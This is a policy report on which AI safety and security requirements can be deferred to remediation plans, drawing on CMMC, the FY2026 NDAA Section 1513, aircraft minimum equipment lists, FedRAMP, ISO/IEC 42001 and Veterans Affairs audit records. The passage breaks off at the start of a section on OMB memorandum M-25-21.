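# Which AI safety requirements should never be deferred to a remediation plan

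## Remediation plans and the question they raise for AI

A remediation plan is a written commitment to fix a known compliance gap by a stated date. It sets out the steps and names the person responsible. Organisations write one when they want to run a system before it meets every applicable rule. The practice is routine in computer security, and regulators, government buyers and companies now have to decide how far to extend it to AI.

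When a developer is ready to release a new model to the public, or a government office is ready to switch on one it has bought, the team has often met most of the safety requirements but not all of them. For example, one test might be half finished, and some engineers might still have wider access to the model's files than the security policy allows. Someone then has to decide, often on release day, which gaps stop the release and which can go into a plan with a deadline. Being too strict keeps a useful system switched off over a formality, but being too lax puts a dangerous one into use with only a promise to fix the gap.

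### Deferrals, waivers, interim measures and gates

In US government security rules, a remediation plan is called a plan of action and milestones (POA&M). Formats vary, but an entry normally lists the gap, the fix, the person responsible for the fix, the milestones and the deadline.

Suppose a company is about to launch an AI assistant for a city tax office, and the contract requires a physical security key for each of its forty administrator accounts. On launch day, thirty accounts have keys, nine are waiting for a delivery, and one belongs to an old backup machine that cannot read a key. The POA&M entry for the nine might record that they rely on passwords alone and make the head of IT operations responsible for issuing keys and turning off password login. Its schedule might have the keys arrive by 5 March, staff enrol them by 12 March, and password login end on 19 March.

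If the city lets the service open on those terms, it grants a *deferral*, which is permission to operate now and meet a requirement later under a remediation plan. The requirement still binds the company. Until the keys arrive, the company blocks logins to the nine accounts from outside its building. This is an *interim measure*, a temporary protection that reduces risk while a deferred requirement is unmet. The gap remains because an intruder already inside the building still needs only a password. The city decides that no key is necessary for the backup machine. This is a *waiver*, a decision that a requirement need not be met in a given case, with or without an end date, and nobody has to work on a fix.

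Phasing in a new law is also different from granting a deferral. If a statute requires keys only from next January, a company that opens without them this autumn has no gap, because the rule does not apply to anyone yet. Lawmakers phase in a rule for a whole class of organisations, whereas an approver grants a deferral to one organisation that is already out of compliance. If the contract had forbidden the service to open until all forty accounts had keys, the requirement would have been a *gate*, meaning one that must be met before a stated step and cannot be deferred.

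The categories overlap. A deferral that keeps being extended is in effect a waiver, and a waiver can outlast the emergency that justified it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, for example, lets the Deputy Secretary of Defense waive the usual reviews for "urgent military need". Congress now requires notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and the expected duration. In *The NDAA*, a legal commentary on recent defence acts, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) proposed a further duty to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end. They warned that without this duty, open-ended waivers could persist for years before anyone in Congress looked at them.

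### What the requirements protect, and when

The question of deferral differs for four kinds of AI safety measure. A *capability evaluation* tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. The test doesn't prevent harm itself, but the choice of other protections depends on its result. *Weight security* protects the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. *Misuse safeguards* stop users from getting harmful help from a model, through refusals, filters on requests and answers, and checks on who holds an account. *Monitoring* means watching a system in use for abuse, faults and intrusions, so that people can respond to an incident and shut the system down if necessary.

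"Release" is also too coarse a word for what a gate can guard. A developer takes several separate steps with a model:

- **Further training** produces a more capable model, and with it a set of weights more worth stealing.
- **Use inside the company** puts the model to work on the developer's own code and research, before any customer sees it.
- **Limited release** gives access to chosen customers or testers, whom the developer can cut off quickly.
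- **General release** opens the model to anyone who signs up, though the developer still runs it and can still change its safeguards.
- **Publication of weights** lets anyone download the model. The developer cannot recall the copies or force new filters onto them.

The list runs roughly from more control to less, but not every risk grows in that order. Model weights can be stolen before launch, so a security requirement that applies only at general release comes too late to protect them during the months of training and internal use.

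Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recently delayed the first of these steps, pretraining, the long stage in which a model first learns from a mass of data. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), who leads the company, announced that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. The delay works much like a gate, because the company tied pretraining to a higher standard of security and alignment than it had at the time. Anthropic set this standard voluntarily, and Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

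### Section 1513 and the Pentagon's AI suppliers

Companies that sell AI to the US military may soon lose this choice. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires. The Secretary must then amend the procurement rules, or take similar action, to make contractors who develop, deploy, store or host such AI follow the framework.

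The definition of protected technology covers model weights, source code, training data, the methods used to build the system, and the software used to evaluate its trustworthiness. The framework must address insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, deliberate tampering, and theft or accidental exposure. It must also address continuous monitoring and incident reporting. It therefore directly concerns weight security and monitoring. The list, which is not exhaustive, does not include tests for dangerous capabilities or safeguards against misuse by ordinary users.

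Requirements should rise with the damage that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. Priority goes to the most capable systems, which would most interest skilled attackers. At the top tier, contractors must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the legal category for government systems used for purposes such as intelligence work and military command. Few commercial AI companies could meet that standard immediately, and suppliers ask for deferrals in that situation.

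Section 1513 leaves open whether they could have one. Congress told the Pentagon to build the framework, as far as feasible, as an extension of its existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks how defence contractors protect sensitive government data. CMMC has its own rules on which requirements a contractor may defer, and an AI framework built on it could inherit them. CMMC is itself unsettled. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the Pentagon halted the programme's second phase in July 2026.

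Congress also requires the Secretary, when writing the contractor rules, to weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the resulting slowdown in AI development and deployment. This does not forbid gates, but it means that anyone who proposes one has to show, for each requirement, that the protection is worth the delay.

The timetable is the weakest part. The framework must include an implementation plan with milestones, resources and measures of progress, much as a POA&M would, but the framework itself has no deadline. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted this omission in *CMMC for AI?* (2026), adding that CMMC began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. If an AI framework took as long, many generations of models would be released before it was ready.

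The only firm deadline was for a status update to the congressional defence committees, due on 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, later noted that the deadline had passed and argued that the content of the framework now mattered more than the report. There is no public sign of whether the Pentagon delivered the update, but this is only weak evidence of a missed deadline, because the law requires delivery to the committees and not publication.

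In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their most advanced AI on its classified networks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Older security rules still apply to those contractors. The AI-specific rules are being phased in with no start date and do not bind anyone yet, so no supplier is in breach of them or has to write a remediation plan. The Pentagon has a separate duty to assess the AI models it uses, but Basumallik and colleagues noted that the assessment method is not due until June 2027 and that the law requires no assessments of major systems until January 2028.

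By contrast, the Pentagon, also called the Department of War, has set a specific target for speed. In its AI strategy memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth called for the latest models to be available to the forces within 30 days of public release. He also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. A programme manager has to satisfy both this memorandum and the security provisions of the defence act. Sean Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, written for the Naval Postgraduate School, examines this problem.

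Proposals in Congress would promote both speed and security. In May 2026, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed in *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* to write the 30-day objective into law, while integrating the section 1513 framework into the fast track to maintain security standards. The same text would require risk mitigation for certain military AI systems in "conditional or temporary operational use", which is close to a legal requirement for interim measures. In October, Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill for contractors with AI deals worth $100 million or more. These contractors would have to report stolen weights within 72 hours of discovery and certify every 90 days that their security disclosures to the Pentagon were still accurate and complete. As Vincent described it, the bill pairs mandatory reporting with voluntary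 guidance, so the Pentagon would learn of more gaps, but a gap would not necessarily stop a system from running.

### The case for each side

One argument for deferral is that new flaws turn up every week and equipment arrives late, so a rule that shut down every system with an open gap would shut down many useful ones. The systems used instead may be older and worse protected. Deferral also lets firms improve in steps, which matters most for small suppliers that could never meet a long list of requirements at once. It may also make companies more honest, since a company that can admit a gap and keep its contract has less reason to hide it.

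Hegseth made a stronger claim for the military case in the January memorandum, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If that were true for every system, hardly any AI safety requirement should be a gate. But he asserted it as a premise for all systems, and Congress had just told his department to weigh the two risks against each other. Waiting still has a real downside. Amodei, who chose to wait, called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

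The argument for gates is that a remediation plan doesn't reduce risk until someone carries it out, so harm can happen between the opening day and the final date. That is tolerable in the tax office, because if an intruder guesses a password in the second week, the company can lock the account, restore the records and issue the keys sooner than planned. But if an intruder steals a model's weights, better security in week five won't retrieve the copy. It is also too late to discover, a month after publishing the weights, that the model gives real assistance with a biological weapon.

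Suppliers also have a stronger incentive to finish safety work if they must do so before launch. After launch, the system has users and perhaps revenue, and an official who wants to enforce the deadline has to shut down something people rely on. ARI, an advocacy group that pressed for section 1513, argued in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that procurement requirements give vendors a market reason to build security in from the start. That reason weakens if vendors expect to win the contract first and do the work later. Gillibrand complained to Vincent that the Pentagon is now moving to deploy powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails in place".

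Neither argument covers every requirement. The case for deferral is good when the interval is short, an interim measure holds and people can repair what goes wrong, but poor when a single failure is permanent. A tax office that opens with nine keys missing and a developer that publishes model weights with one evaluation missing may both be five weeks from full compliance, but only the tax office can still reverse its decision in week four.

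## How existing rules decide what may wait

An official comparing the tax office with the model developer could easily tell which of them could be allowed to start with a requirement unmet. Releases are rarely that simple, because a large system may have more than a hundred requirements and the person approving it may not understand them all. Rule-writers therefore usually sort requirements in advance, and they first choose the form of the rule. They can let everything wait except the items on a forbidden list, or nothing except the items on a permitted list. They can also assign points to each requirement or grade each failure by severity. The form matters most when there is a gap nobody foresaw, which may wait under a forbidden list but not under a permitted one.

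### Points and a forbidden list in CMMC

Section 1513 could make the Pentagon's CMMC scheme the basis of the AI security framework. The scheme's rules on remediation plans differ across its three levels. They are set out in *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), published in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

Level 1 is for contractors that hold only routine information about a federal contract. They must fully meet its 15 basic requirements. They cannot defer any of them to a remediation plan, so all 15 are gates.

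Level 2 is for contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government data. Its 110 requirements come from a standard of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A contractor that meets all of them scores 110. For each unmet requirement, the assessor subtracts five points if the gap could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or to theft of the data, three if its effect would be specific and confined, and one if its effect would be limited or indirect. The total can be negative.

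A contractor with gaps can still win the contract if it earns a *conditional status*, a time-limited approval that lapses if the contractor does not complete its remediation plan. It needs at least 80% of the maximum score, which is 88 points. Every gap in the plan must be worth one point, with an exception for encryption, and none may be among six requirements that the regulation lists by name. If none of the six is missing, the arithmetic works out as follows:

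| Gaps at the assessment | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 one-point gaps | 88 | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point gaps | 87 | No status |
| One five-point gap | 105 | No status |
| Unvalidated encryption (three points) and 19 one-point gaps | 88 | Conditional status |
| Unvalidated encryption and 20 one-point gaps | 87 | No status |

A contractor with 105 points can fail while one with 88 passes, because the two tests catch different problems. The limit on points per gap stops a contractor with one serious gap, however good the rest of its security is, and the 80% threshold stops one with too many minor gaps. The scoring is weaker on combinations of gaps. One small gap might let an intruder in and another might hide the traces, yet the assessor subtracts one point for each without considering their combined effect.

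A requirement's point value usually determines whether it can wait. The regulation gives 42 requirements a value of five and 14 a value of three, and none of these can wait. Adding the six named items and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) brings the total that can never wait to 63 of the 110 requirements. Another 46 can wait, and encryption can in some circumstances. Someone who read only the list of six would therefore think CMMC far more lenient than it is.

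Multi-factor authentication and encryption are the only two requirements for which an assessor can give partial credit. A contractor loses five points if nobody uses multi-factor authentication, but only three if only remote users and administrators use it. Both deductions are too large for the requirement to be deferred. The tax office where nine administrators used only passwords could not have opened under this rule.

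A contractor loses five points if it has no encryption and three if it uses an encryption product that has not passed the government's validation programme. It may defer the requirement in the second case, despite the three points. This exception is sensible because unvalidated encryption probably still protects the data, so it serves as something like an interim measure.

The points also reflect NIST's purpose in designing the requirements, which was to protect the confidentiality of government data, so they may not suit other assets. In the preamble to the final rule, the Department of Defense (2024) answered a question about insider threats by citing three requirements. Two are at Level 2, on insider threat awareness and on the use of administrator functions, and each is worth one point. The third is at Level 3 and is not on that level's list of requirements that can't be deferred. A contractor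 may therefore defer any of the three. That might be acceptable for a supplier of aircraft parts, but an employee who copies a model's weights could do permanent damage, and section 1513 specifically covers insider threats. If the Pentagon builds its AI framework on CMMC, it should rescore the requirements instead of copying the points.

### Why a document is on the list

Five of the six requirements named as non-deferrable at Level 2 are worth only one point each, so a contractor could defer them if they were not named. They cover connections to outside systems, control of what the contractor posts publicly, escorts for visitors, logs of physical access, and management of locks, keys and similar devices. The likely reason for naming them is consistency, because all five also belong to the basic set at Level 1. Otherwise, a contractor with more sensitive data could postpone a visitor log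 that a contractor with routine data had to have from the start.

The sixth is the system security plan, a document that describes the contractor's systems and how they meet each requirement. The Pentagon added it to the list of requirements that can't be deferred only in the final version of the rule, according to *Cybersecurity Matured*, by the law firm Crowell. At first sight, the plan seems ideal to defer, because it blocks no intruder and a competent team could write it after the contract starts.

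The Department of Defense had a practical reason for not letting the system security plan wait. It wrote in the preamble that the plan is "foundational" to the assessment because it gives the assessor the information needed to carry one out. An assessor who does not know which computers hold the data, or how the contractor claims to protect them, cannot check the other 109 requirements. The plan therefore has no point value. If it is missing or out of date, the assessor does not deduct points but records that the assessment could not be completed.

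A security plan is a gate for a different reason than the five-point requirements, which are gates because missing one leaves the system open to serious harm. Without a security plan, nobody can say how open the system is, so an approver who deferred the plan would be accepting a risk of unknown size. The same reasoning applies to any requirement that supplies the facts for judging the others, even if it prevents no harm itself.

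### Level 3 and the 180-day limit

Level 3 adds 24 requirements for contractors whose data would attract the most capable attackers. The Department of Defense expected only about one percent of contractors to need it. Each requirement is worth one point, so only the list of requirements that cannot be deferred separates serious gaps from minor ones. The 80% threshold also applies. Twenty out of 24 is 83% and nineteen is 79%, so a contractor can defer at most four requirements. It must also have closed every Level 2 gap before the Level 3 assessment begins.

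Seven of the 24 can never wait. Two require a security operations centre, which watches the network for attacks, and a cyber incident response team, both staffed by people who are ready to act. If a contractor deferred these along with other protections, an attacker could use one of the other gaps unnoticed. Four more concern analysis and planning: a risk assessment based on current threats, a written rationale for the chosen protections, a plan for supply chain risks, and a response to those risks. The last requires protecting specialised equipment that cannot run ordinary security measures. Like the security plan at Level 2, several of these mainly help people understand the risk.

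At both levels, a contractor has 180 days to finish its remediation plan. A *closeout check* then assesses only the open items, to confirm that the contractor has met the deferred requirements. Government assessors carry it out at Level 3. At Level 2, an independent assessment firm does, or the contractor itself if the contract asks only for a self-assessment. If any item is still open after 180 days, the conditional status expires. The contractor then can't win further contracts that require that level for the same systems, and the Pentagon can use its normal contractual remedies on the current one. The final certificate lasts three years from the date of the conditional one, so taking longer to finish the plan doesn't extend it.

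Self-assessment is the weak point, since the company with the gap also certifies that the gap is closed. This route matters more during the Pentagon's pause on mandatory independent assessments, which Alspach (2026) describes in *CMMC*. A senior company official must formally affirm compliance after the closeout check and every year after that, which offers some protection. Several companies objected to this duty when the Pentagon proposed it, which suggests that it has some force. They were worried that a false statement could expose them to claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government.

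### The objections to a strict cap

The Department of Defense received more than forty comments on remediation plans. Some commenters wanted one to three more years, or no deadline. Others wanted to be able to apply for an extension when the original date proved impracticable, or to defer requirements worth more than one point. MITRE (2024), a non-profit research organisation that works for the government, warned that the Department would pay rising prices and that some work might go undone while contractors struggled to get certified. It asked whether the Department could loosen the rules for remediation plans, drop requirements that many contractors fail, or lower the pass mark for contractors with good evidence of mitigation.

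Giving credit for mitigation is a more reasonable proposal than relying on failure rates. A high failure rate shows that a requirement is difficult, but it is little evidence of whether the requirement is important, and attackers may well prefer the gaps that most companies have. A contractor that has disconnected a vulnerable machine from the network is in a better position than one that has only promised to repair it, yet both get the same score.

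The Department rejected all of this. It called the 180 days and the choice of deferrable items "a risk-based decision" and held that no plan should stay open longer, whichever requirement it covered. It also declined to let contractors rely more on their own risk judgements, because it had to enforce the rules uniformly. This argument is stronger than it may seem, because contractors hire the firms that assess them. An assessor with wide discretion would be under pressure to use it in the client's favour, and fixed points leave less to argue about.

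The rule is also less rigid than its critics suggested. If a contractor fails a requirement, the assessor may, under certain conditions, retest it during the assessment or within ten business days afterward. A contractor that can fix a five-point gap in a week may still pass. For this kind of gap, a quick retest offers much of the benefit of a deferral without letting the contractor start work with the gap open.

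CMMC also makes an exception for software flaws and similar problems that appear after a requirement has been in place. Contractors can handle them in an "operational plan of action", which is separate from the remediation plan and has no 180-day limit. If the contractor reviews the flaw and shows progress, the assessor counts the requirement as met. CMMC also allows an "enduring exception", which this report treats as a waiver, where full compliance is impossible, as with some old equipment. The assessor then counts the requirement as met if the security plan describes the exception and any mitigations.

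A gap in encryption can move from one category to another. The Department acknowledged that validating an encryption product can take more than 180 days, so a contractor waiting for its vendor could do everything right and still lose its status. The Department answered that such delays might count as temporary deficiencies or enduring exceptions. This is fair to the contractor, but the one high-value gap allowed to wait 180 days may end up in a category with no fixed deadline. When someone outside the company controls the repair, a rule-writer should decide in advance what happens if the repair is late.

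### Aircraft lists and the Spanair crash

Airlines work from the opposite default, under which everything that affects safety must work at departure unless a list allows it to be out of order. Each airline has its own *minimum equipment list*, based on a master list for the type of aircraft. The lists exist because an aircraft has thousands of parts, some of which are likely to be broken at any time, and grounding it for every fault would cancel many flights for problems as minor as a broken reading light.

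An entry on the list attaches conditions to the permission to fly. It may require technicians to secure or disconnect the broken item, or pilots to change how they fly, and it limits how long the airline may leave the item unrepaired. In effect, someone has studied each deferral and written down the interim measure before the fault occurs. A technician at the gate with a delayed flight only has to check whether the part is on the list and what conditions apply, rather than work out whether the aircraft is safe without it.

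Even this careful system can fail, as an accident in Madrid shows. On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 was about to leave for Gran Canaria when its pilots noticed an abnormally high reading from the outside air temperature probe. The probe has a heater, which should be off on the ground. The temperature on the flight recorder was 56 °C when the aircraft began to taxi and climbed to 104 °C. The captain phoned the airline's maintenance centre, whose staff told him to reset a circuit breaker, which he said he had already done. He then took the aircraft back to its stand.

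According to BAAA, an archive of aircraft accidents, a mechanic confirmed the fault, checked the section on the probe heater in the minimum equipment list, and cut power to the heater by opening its circuit breaker. The mechanic proposed to release the aircraft in that condition, and the captain accepted.

About an hour after the first attempt, the crew tried again. This time they forgot to extend the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed. A cockpit alarm should have warned them, but it did not sound. The aircraft stalled just after take-off and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. Spain's accident commission, CIAIAC, approved its final report in July 2011. The English version, *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, attributed the accident mainly to the crew, who had missed several checks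 that would have revealed the error, and listed the alarm's failure as a contributing factor.

The heater and the alarm may have failed for the same reason. GCS Safety's *Safety Sense* (2020) explains that one relay controls both on this type of aircraft, switching the heater on only in the air and the alarm on only on the ground. A relay wrongly in its in-flight setting would explain why the heater came on at the stand and the alarm was off during take-off. Investigators also found many earlier cases in the worldwide fleet where the alarm failed alongside a fault in the probe heating. They examined the relay from the wreckage three times but could not reliably establish why the alarm had failed, so the shared cause is plausible but unproven.

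Even so, the list had a gap, because its entry for the heater contained no instruction to test the take-off alarm before releasing the aircraft. The mechanic had to consider whether the aircraft could fly without a heated probe, and it could. But the heater was working at the wrong time, and the more important question was why. Opening the circuit breaker turned the heater off, which removed the only visible sign that the relay might be faulty. The commission later recommended that European regulators clarify the need to find the source of a malfunction before anyone uses a minimum equipment list.

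The crew's omissions were the main cause, and a forbidden list would have been no safer than a permitted one, since it would also have let the heater wait. The case does show, however, that a deferral is only as sound as the diagnosis behind it. Suppose an AI developer finds that its filter misses some harmful requests in Portuguese, and defers the repair because few customers write in Portuguese. If the real cause is a failed language detector that also feeds the abuse monitoring, the developer has deferred a much larger problem than the one in its plan.

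### Deadlines by severity and failures by degree

CMMC gives every item in a remediation plan the same 180 days. When a commenter asked how this deadline would apply to findings rated critical, high, medium or low, the Department of Defense replied that it did not apply to severity levels of that kind. FedRAMP, the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, gives a provider less time to repair a severe flaw than a minor one. There are also a few federal mandates that the provider can't postpone with a remediation plan. The two regimes sometimes protect the same data, because a defence contractor that stores sensitive government data with a commercial cloud provider must choose one that meets FedRAMP's "Moderate" standard or its equivalent.

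Deadlines based on severity suit a service that runs all the time and in which people find new flaws every week. They require engineers to repair the worst flaws first, while a single deadline for all flaws gives a company no reason to start with the hard repairs. But even a very short deadline leaves the worst flaws open for a while, and an attacker may need only an afternoon to exploit one. Some protections therefore have to be in place before the service opens, which is why FedRAMP also needs its absolute mandates.

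The fourth regime is certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. The auditor grades each failure to meet the standard, called a *nonconformity*, rather than the requirement itself. A nonconformity is major if it casts doubt on whether the management system can do its job, and minor otherwise. The organisation must correct a major nonconformity before it can be certified, but for a minor one it needs only a plan that the auditor accepts.

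Suppose the standard requires a company to assess the risks of its AI systems. If the company has no method for doing so, the failure is major. If it has a good method but applied it to only eleven of its twelve systems, it has failed the same requirement, but the failure is probably minor. A CMMC assessor can't make this distinction for most requirements. Each one is divided into several objectives, and a contractor that misses one applicable objective fails the whole requirement and loses all the points for it. A contractor could therefore lose its chance of a certificate over a small shortfall in a five-point requirement.

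Grading by degree is fairer in such cases, and it lets an auditor treat a cluster of related minor failures as a sign of a major one, which CMMC's subtraction does not allow. But the result depends heavily on the judgement of an auditor whom the organisation usually pays. A more basic limit for AI safety is that a management standard concerns how a company makes decisions. A company with excellent procedures could earn the certificate and still have a model that helps people make weapons, so the absence of major nonconformities is not enough to justify a release.

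### What speaks for each form

| Regime | Default | What may never wait | Cap on open items | Time limit | Closeout check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 1 | Nothing may wait | All 15 requirements | None allowed | None | Not needed |
| CMMC Level 2 | Only low-value gaps may wait | 63 of 110 requirements | 22 one-point gaps, or unvalidated encryption and 19 | 180 days | The contractor or an independent firm |
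| CMMC Level 3 | A gap may wait unless its requirement is on the list | Seven of 24 requirements, and all of Level 2 | Four | 180 days | Government assessors |
| Minimum equipment list | Equipment must work unless it is on the list | Everything not on the list | Conditions in each entry | Set in each entry | Technicians certify the repair |
| FedRAMP | Flaws may wait until a deadline | A few federal mandates | The approver judges the total risk | Shorter for severe flaws | Continuous monitoring |
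| ISO/IEC 42001 | Minor failures may wait | Major failures | Related minor failures can count as major | Set in the accepted plan | The auditor follows up |

A complete ban on deferral works when the list of requirements is short and every item is cheap to meet, as at CMMC Level 1. It would be hard to defend for a hundred requirements, because some would certainly be trivial, and officials who see a trivial item hold up a useful system start looking for ways around the rule.

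A points system is predictable. A contractor can calculate its own score months before the assessment and decide which gaps to close first, and two honest assessors should reach the same result. But whoever sets the points has to know how much harm each gap could do. NIST and the Pentagon had years of experience with stolen documents. People have much less experience with stolen model weights or misuse of the most capable models, so an exact score for an AI developer would be more precise than current knowledge justifies.

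A forbidden list names only the worst gaps, the ones that may not be deferred, so it takes less knowledge to write. It is also quick to write and easy to explain, and most AI rules will probably take this form first. But its writers have to anticipate every serious gap. When developers give a model a new ability, such as running for days without supervision, the protections it needs won't be on a list written earlier, so the rules will let developers defer them.

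With a permitted list, forgetting an item leads to a delay instead of an unprotected release, because someone has to show that an item can wait before anyone may postpone it. This is a better default for steps that a developer cannot reverse, such as publishing weights, where an unnecessary delay lasts weeks but an unnecessary risk could be permanent. It is a poor default for small changes to a running service, which the developer can withdraw within minutes. Writing the aircraft lists also required extensive knowledge of how each part fails and what else depends on it. An AI regulator would start with much less, so its first permitted list would probably be short.

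## How long deferred requirements stay open in practice

A limit such as CMMC's 180 days only works if people finish on time, or if someone acts when they don't. An approver who accepts a remediation plan therefore takes the risk that the work will be late. Government auditors and reporters have recorded what happened at a few organisations. Their records don't give an average across all organisations, but they show which work tends to run late and what happens to a running system when the deadline passes.

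### Five systems at Veterans Affairs

A 2022 law required the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides care at more than 1,300 medical facilities, to hire an independent assessor for its cybersecurity and then write a plan to fix what the assessor found. The VA hired MITRE, which examined five systems whose failure could severely disrupt the department's work. MITRE scanned the systems for flaws, checked their settings, ran test scripts and interviewed the security teams. Between September 2023 and February 2024, it reported 442 findings, of which 29 were high-risk, 155 moderate and 258 low.

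The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then tracked the repairs. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025), the department reported fixing 215 of the 442 by October 2024, when it sent its plan to Congress, and 379 (86%) by July 2025.

Department policy allows 60 days to fix a high-risk flaw and 90 days for a moderate one, and leaves low-risk flaws to the owner of each system. Engineers seem to have prioritized the serious flaws. By July 2025 they had fixed 93% of high-risk flaws, 87% of moderate ones and 84% of low-risk ones. But two high-risk flaws had been open for 17 to 21 months, at least eight times as long as the policy allows.

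Flaws can stay open past the 60-day deadline. If engineers can't fix a flaw in time, under the policy they must write a POA&M with an estimated date for fixing it. In March 2025, more than a year after MITRE reported them, seven high-risk or moderate flaws had neither a repair nor a plan, though all seven had one or the other by July. For another high-risk flaw, the estimated date had passed 15 months earlier and nobody had changed it. Updating the date matters because it at least forces someone to decide again whether the risk is acceptable.

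The October 2024 plan gave one completion date for each system, which makes it possible to compare promises with results:

| System | Findings | Promised date | Fixed by July 2025 | High-risk flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 | 31 December 2025 | 96 | 1 |
| 2 | 65 | 2 January 2028 | 33 | 0 |
| 3 | 107 | 30 March 2025 | 107 | 0 |
| 4 | 56 | 31 January 2025 | 47 | 1 |
| 5 | 107 | 31 December 2024 | 96 | 0 |

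Three of the dates had passed by July 2025, and the department had finished only one of those three systems. Three is a tiny sample, but these dates were relatively easy to forecast, since the teams had known about the flaws for months and two of the dates were less than four months away when the department sent the plan.

The department did much worse on repairs that engineers couldn't make at a computer. MITRE had also described 11 areas of weakness in how the department runs its security programme, such as slow work on vulnerable medical devices and offices that didn't coordinate with each other. The department listed 55 actions in response and had completed 20 of them by July 2025. The final date for the medical device work moved from September 2025 to May 2027. Officials blamed staff cuts, pending modernisation projects and decisions they were waiting for others to make. For the late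 repairs to the five systems, they cited money, staff and a system migration.

The items that stayed open were more often those that needed a budget, new staff or someone else's decision, not simply the most dangerous ones. A count of closed items doesn't show this, because installing a patch and reorganising an office each count as one. An AI developer's remediation plan would probably also mix quick and slow items, such as removing forty engineers from an access list, which takes an afternoon, and hiring and training a team to review suspicious accounts, which takes months. An approver who hears that nine in ten items are closed should ask what the remaining items are.

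GAO judged the department's data reliable enough for its purpose and found that the department's response "generally met" the requirements, but the count of repairs comes from the department's own tracking, not from a closeout check on every item. The five systems are also not a random sample, even of this department's systems. MITRE picked critical systems with high or moderate risk scores, which may be older and harder to repair than most. But two congressional committees were waiting for the results, which is more pressure than most remediation plans get. It is unclear whether the difficulty of the repairs slowed the work more than the pressure sped it up, so it would be a mistake to apply the 86% to an AI company.

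Average repair times can also mislead, because they leave out flaws that are still open. If a team closes nine flaws in 30 days each and leaves a tenth open for two years, the reported average is still 30 days. An approver should also ask how long the unresolved flaws have been open.

### The 2026 audit and the department's reply

The department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, publishes a security audit every year. For VA OIG's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the accounting firm CliftonLarsonAllen tested 24 systems at 11 facilities and in the department's cloud between April and October 2025. The audit, published in July 2026, contains 19 recommendations. Of the previous year's 23 recommendations, 17 were still open, some with new wording.

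Two of the six recommendations that the auditors closed concern remediation plans. One asked staff to keep the plans up to date, which GAO had listed as undone in July 2025, and the other asked for proof of repair before anyone closed an item. The auditors no longer found either problem. But they kept open the recommendation on flaws that engineers can't fix within the policy's time limits, so the paperwork seems to have improved faster than the repairs. They also noted that the plans left out certain known deficiencies.

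The department rejected all 19 recommendations. It argued that the auditors had assessed its IT security at a single point in time, although it manages security continuously, and that many of the recommended actions were under way or already done. As evidence of progress, it said it had cut the number of remediation plans more than a year old by 93%. Its ambitious targets include fixing every top-priority vulnerability within two weeks, according to *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*, an article on the government technology news site FedScoop.

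If the 93% cut reflects real repairs, it is a strong response to the complaint that plans never end. But the department gave no counts, so the cut could be from 1,000 plans to 70 or from 100 to seven. It also didn't explain how the old plans left the list. Engineers might have repaired the flaws, but officials might also have accepted some of the risks permanently, or closed an old plan and opened a new one for the same flaw. The auditors closed the recommendation on proof of repair, which is some reason to believe that engineers repaired the flaws. An approver who sees a percentage like this in an AI company's progress report should ask for the number of plans at the start, the number closed by repair, and the age of those that remain.

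In the audit, the department listed its remediation plans, along with intrusion detection and logging, as mitigations for flaws it couldn't patch. The auditors replied that these did not always reduce the risk from those flaws. They were right, at least about the plans. A plan to fix a flaw later doesn't reduce the risk in the meantime, so a deferral needs a separate interim measure.

The auditors also found that the department's independent assessment team could examine only a small portion of the systems that came up for authorisation each year. The department replied that federal standards let it tailor assessments to risk. The auditors agreed, but objected that the people who supported a system were often the ones who assessed it. The department has since set a target of independently assessing every system that comes up for authorisation in fiscal 2026.

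### A deadline for high-impact AI

The closest case in AI comes from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies. On 3 April 2025, OMB issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. This memorandum, known as M-25-21, gave agencies 365 days to apply minimum practices to *high-impact* AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Examples include software that helps diagnose patients or identify criminal suspects.

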